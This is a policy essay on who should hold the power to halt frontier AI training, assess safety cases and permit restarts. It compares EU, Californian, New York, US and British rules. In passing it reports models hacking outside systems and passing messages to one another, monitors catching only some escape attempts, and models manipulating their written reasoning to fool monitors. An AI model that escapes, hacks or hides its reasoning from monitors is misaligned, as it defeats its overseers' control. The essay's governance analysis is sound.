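In both of its 2026 pauses, OpenAI stopped the work, chose the standard for restarting, judged whether it had met that standard, and restarted. Other hazardous industries usually divide these decisions among different people, because they need different skills and mistakes in them have different consequences.

### Four powers

Setting the tolerable risk means deciding how much danger people should have to bear. In the paused developer's case, the decision is whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 a year, and expertise in training models doesn't make anyone better at that judgment. Assessing the safety case means finding out whether the evidence shows that the risk is below the limit, which takes technical skill and access to the company's systems.

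A premature restart can do far more harm than an unnecessary halt, so it makes sense to let many people stop a run, including a junior engineer on the night shift, but to let only someone with no stake in the schedule restart it.

Aviation works roughly this way. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later. Neither regulator needed the other's agreement. Boeing could not decide for itself that the aircraft was ready to return to service, and the FAA took 20 months to allow it. Before the crashes, the FAA had assessed the aircraft less carefully, letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

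Someone who holds one power can also end up exercising another. If the limit is defined only by a word such as "acceptable", whoever assesses the safety case sets the limit by deciding what the word means. A body that can permit resumption but can't see the evidence has to rely on the assessor's judgment.

### Who could hold them

A developer's executives know the most about the model and can act fastest, but they are the least independent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When the report appeared, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until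 it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is a sensible precaution, but also an admission that a share sale could distort such decisions. Executives should always be able to halt a run, but their lack of independence makes them a poor choice to decide when it is safe to restart one.

A board can overrule or dismiss executives, but directors get most of their information from the executives they oversee. In an ordinary company, directors also owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a catastrophe would kill. A committee of independent directors is better suited to a narrower job, such as hearing from a safety team whose warnings the executives have rejected.

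Outside reviewers can have the necessary technical skill, and METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report shows they can get the necessary access. Their independence depends on who appoints them. Suppose competent reviewers' estimates scatter around the true risk, with a typical error of a factor of ten in either direction. A developer that could consult five reviewers and submit the lowest estimate would typically submit one about 15 times too low, even if all five reviewers were honest. Reviewers also have no power of their own, so a company can proceed despite their objections.

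An industry agreement could hold every member to the same limit, which would relieve some of the competitive pressure to restart early. But each member would prefer a limit it already meets, and no member represents the public. Gan notes that writing standards together may raise antitrust concerns, although agreements on safety or the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output. Secretly breaking the agreement would also improve a member's chance of winning the race, so somebody would have to check compliance.

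Only a government can force an unwilling company to stop, and only a government answers to at least some of the people exposed. But it is usually slower and knows less, and it has its own interests. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Experts also move between government and the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Britain's AI minister, that Matt Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to go on chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. A public body that judges safety cases would need rules on conflicts of interest at least as strict as those for private reviewers.

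On these grounds, a government should set the limit and permit resumption, outside experts whom the developer did not choose should assess the case, and anyone close to the run should be able to stop it. No jurisdiction has divided these roles this way.

### What current rules assign

| Rules | Who sets the tolerable risk | Who assesses the case | Who can halt a training run | Who permits resumption |
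|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company, subject to challenge by the European Commission | The company, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can also evaluate models | The company; the Commission's power before release is unclear | The company |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company; the state receives summaries and incident reports | The company | The company |
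| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | The company, with a state office to oversee it | The company | The company |
| White House accord | Nobody named | An internal team and an outside auditor | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| United Kingdom | No law | The AI Security Institute, if companies cooperate | No law | No law |

The European Union goes furthest. Companies can voluntarily sign its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to writing "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for their most capable models. For each serious risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and they must apply these tiers with a safety margin. They also commit to continuing a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable,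 they must first reduce them.

Unusually, these commitments cover a decision to resume training. But each company writes the criteria that it then applies to itself, and the code contains no figure such as 1 in 10,000. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, ask the company to justify its criteria, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power over a paused training run is less certain, because the Act requires companies to assess risks from development but exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

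SB 53, the California law whose definition of catastrophe covers more than 50 deaths, doesn't limit risk or require developers to get permission. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. That maximum is less than a millionth of the value of a $1.4 trillion company. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

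*Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the thinking behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait too long, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 therefore has companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This is a good way for a government to learn about a new technology, but the Carnegie team regards it as only a first step and asks California to build up its evaluation capacity and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

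Checking whether a company kept its promises is an incomplete way to decide when a pause should end. A state official can verify that the company kept them without anyone having decided whether the promised level of risk was tolerable. The official may also receive the evidence after training has restarted.

New York nearly adopted a firmer rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later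 ones. Even the original wording covered only the release of models, so it would not have stopped a developer from resuming training. The Carnegie team reports that Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has left the standard to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

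The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from all of them and oversee the fixes.

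The accord is voluntary. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety.

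Outside audits and independent board committees would improve on some companies' current practice. But the auditor checks whether the controls work, and a control can work as designed and still leave too much risk. Suppose a company designs its monitors to catch 90% of escape attempts, and they do. The auditor can give the company a clean report, but the accord sets no limit for judging whether the remaining 10% is tolerable. The accord also does not specify who must stop a training run after a bad audit, or who must agree before it restarts.

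In Gan's model, companies race faster when safeguards improve. If audits made safety research more productive, companies would also race faster, and this would undo between 26% and 34% of the resulting reduction in risk.

### The British committee's answer

British MPs reached a very different conclusion from Trump's. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wants researchers and companies to inform these decisions but not make them.

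The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among them, nobody has defined acceptable harm or set risk thresholds, officials have no legal power to gain access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and the government can't restrict or halt deployment. The committee lists weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies as a separate gap, so it treats the period before release as a public concern.

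Britain's AI Security Institute can test models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. The committee warns that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments differ. Such a disagreement is likely during an expensive pause. At present, if the institute told the paused developer that its sandbox was inadequate, the developer could restart anyway.

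The report comes from a parliamentary committee, which can recommend laws but can't make them. None of the ten gaps it identifies concerns who may end a pause that a company began voluntarily. The report also acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it could not stop the model from being trained abroad, and a model that escaped could still reach Britain. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention, which it hopes Britain can advance during its G20 presidency in 2027.

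### Common thresholds

Some people inside the companies also want rules that no single company controls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and so one of the leaders who can veto a training run there, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes his judgment that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the position, from a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI will hold back on its own when it has to, but enforcing commitments to formal safety bars requires wider coordination.

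OpenAI has likewise proposed safety thresholds for the whole industry, but it isn't pausing while it waits for them. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

A common threshold would be fairer to the companies but could still be unfair to the public, which bears their combined risk. It therefore matters who sets the threshold, as well as whether every company follows it. In the AI Futures Project's scheme, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets the cap.

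A regulator would still need the companies' knowledge to write the threshold. Pachocki concedes that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, which monitors a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. A regulator unaware of this problem could base a rule on evidence that OpenAI had already begun to doubt.

### Accepting a risk for people who did not agree

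A company may risk its own money, and its staff may accept a risk to themselves if they are properly warned. The paused developer's decision is different because nearly everyone it puts at risk is outside the company. If the catastrophe is extinction, the employees of an 8,000-person company would make up about one millionth of the deaths.

According to Basu, who cites Reuters, Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale warned prospective investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who reads this can decide not to buy, but that doesn't remove the risk. People who were never going to buy shares face the same risk without receiving the warning or having a choice.

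The company can reasonably reply that nobody can live without imposing some risk on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines fly over houses without asking each person for permission. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick recognized that this is a problem for a theory of individual rights, because a ban on every action that might harm someone without their consent would forbid almost everything. So the developer can't be required to get unanimous consent, since at least one of 8 billion people would always refuse.

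Something else then has to make the risk acceptable. Compensation can do this for some risks, as when a factory that pollutes a river pays the people downstream. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

Another candidate is fair exchange. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic comes close to such a system, since most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads, and public authorities set the speed limits. With frontier AI, a few companies create the danger and everyone bears it. A farmer who never uses AI may benefit from a cure it discovers, but the company decides how much risk the farmer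 bears for it and keeps much of the profit.

A developer can't assume that people would consent if they understood the benefits, especially when it profits from that assumption. They might consent, but people who are well informed about AI disagree about its risks by factors of a hundred or more. People usually settle disagreements about a shared risk through a political process. Ministers made the decision for Canvey Island, and residents who disliked it knew whom to blame and could vote against the government.

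Trump told the companies to police themselves, which arguably gives them an elected government's authority to set the standard, since voters chose the president and Congress is free to pass a stricter law. But letting companies police themselves is different from accepting a level of risk. The accord contains no limit on risk, in numbers or words, so it's hard to say what risk the government is supposed to have accepted on the public's behalf.

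Approval by one government is incomplete, because American voters can't consent for people in Nigeria or for future generations. That is a reason to want an international agreement, but it doesn't strengthen the company's claim to set the standard, because the company answers to even fewer of the people affected.

A pause also affects people without their consent, including patients whom a better model might have saved. This makes it harder to say that a government should always refuse permission, but it doesn't give the developer any more right to choose between one group's lives and another's. Until a public limit exists, the developer can hold itself to a strict one and publish it. If it resumes at a risk that no public body has approved, it should say so plainly.

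### Whether governments know enough

Companies can object that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to decide. This is often true when the task is assessing evidence, and the British committee itself says that the government can't manage AI safety without assembling the right skills. The objection is much weaker when applied to public limits on risk, since Parliament could judge how much danger the people of Canvey Island should bear without knowing how to design a gas terminal.

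The pauses in recombinant DNA research in the 1970s are a test of what non-experts can do. In July 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, attended mostly by scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium in July 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study whether the work should go ahead. The members included a nurse, an engineer and a local businessman, and none worked on recombinant DNA. The board spent more than 100 hours on the task and heard experts from both sides. In January 1977, it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed, with some safeguards stricter than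 the federal ones.

This example shows that ordinary people can follow a technical dispute, ask for more protection and still approve the research, though companies sometimes assume that a public body would always refuse. It doesn't show that a lay board would catch a real danger, because the research has since proved much safer than its critics feared. The board also had detailed federal guidelines to build on, and AI has nothing comparable.

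The two jobs overlap. A government needs experts to work out which test of what a model may do corresponds to a risk "below 1 in 10,000". It can employ them, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute, and give them a right of access so that they don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess.

### Whether governments could act in time

Timing is a harder problem. OpenAI's two-week summer pause had ended before Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask, among other things, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Onwurah asked for an answer by 18 September, and another OpenAI model reached the internet on 20 September.

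The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October, during OpenAI's second pause. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind straight afterwards. OpenAI had restarted training by 23 October, 26 days before the committee published its recommendations.

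This timetable doesn't show how quickly a regulator could act, because a parliamentary inquiry isn't meant to decide on a single training run. The US Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold, and the company may resume only when the agency agrees. Once the company has fully answered the agency's concerns, the agency must reply within 30 days, which is about as long as OpenAI's autumn pause lasted. The agency can meet this deadline because it already has its powers, staff and rules of evidence when a trial goes wrong. A government would likewise need to hire staff before the next pause begins to avoid acting too late again.

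The US government can also act quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and they finished on schedule. But according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the document. Unless it does, people outside the process can't hold anyone to the standard.

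A deadline for the regulator also requires a rule for missed deadlines. If permission is automatic after 30 days, an overworked office may approve a dangerous run by doing nothing. If the pause continues, officials can block a project indefinitely without giving a reason. When the harm could be irreversible, the pause should continue, but the regulator should have to explain the delay publicly and the developer should be able to take the matter to court.

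### Fixing the standard before the pause

The risk limit and much of the rest of the standard are worth settling before a pause, but nobody can write all the tests in advance. If a developer had promised in June 2026 that, after any incident, it would resume once it had repaired its network controls, it might have kept that promise without noticing that its models had been passing messages to one another.

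The risk limit, the reviewers, their access and their time can all be fixed before a pause begins. The reviewers can then choose tests that suit the particular failure. Whoever sets the limit may have to change it later, as evidence or public opinion changes. A tighter limit could apply immediately, but a looser one should apply only to later pauses. Otherwise, the developer would have a strong reason to lobby for a looser limit while its computers sat idle.

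### When the reviewer and the developer disagree

Suppose the reviewer puts the risk of resuming at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the developer puts it at 1 in a million. An obvious compromise is to combine the two figures, but the method decides the result. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together:

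√(0.001 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000032.

That is about 1 in 32,000, well within the limit. Under this method, a developer can win any dispute by lowering its own estimate far enough, so its figure should not count towards the result. The developer can give the reviewer its evidence, and the reviewer can revise the estimate if the evidence is good.

Establishing what the dispute is about also helps. If the two sides disagree about whether a monitor would catch an escape, they can often design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. If they agree on the risk but not on whether it is tolerable, no test will help, and whoever sets the limit should decide. Training should stay paused in the meantime. A second reviewer, chosen by neither side, could settle a factual dispute within a fixed time, and both reviewers' opinions should be public apart from details that would help an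 attacker.

No public body currently has the authority to settle such a dispute. A developer could commit in its published framework not to resume training after a serious incident until a named outside reviewer agrees. If it trained in California and ignored the reviewer, the state's attorney general could seek a fine under SB 53 because the company had not followed its own framework. The fine would be small, and the company could avoid it by rewriting the framework first. It would then have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the training run might have finished by then.
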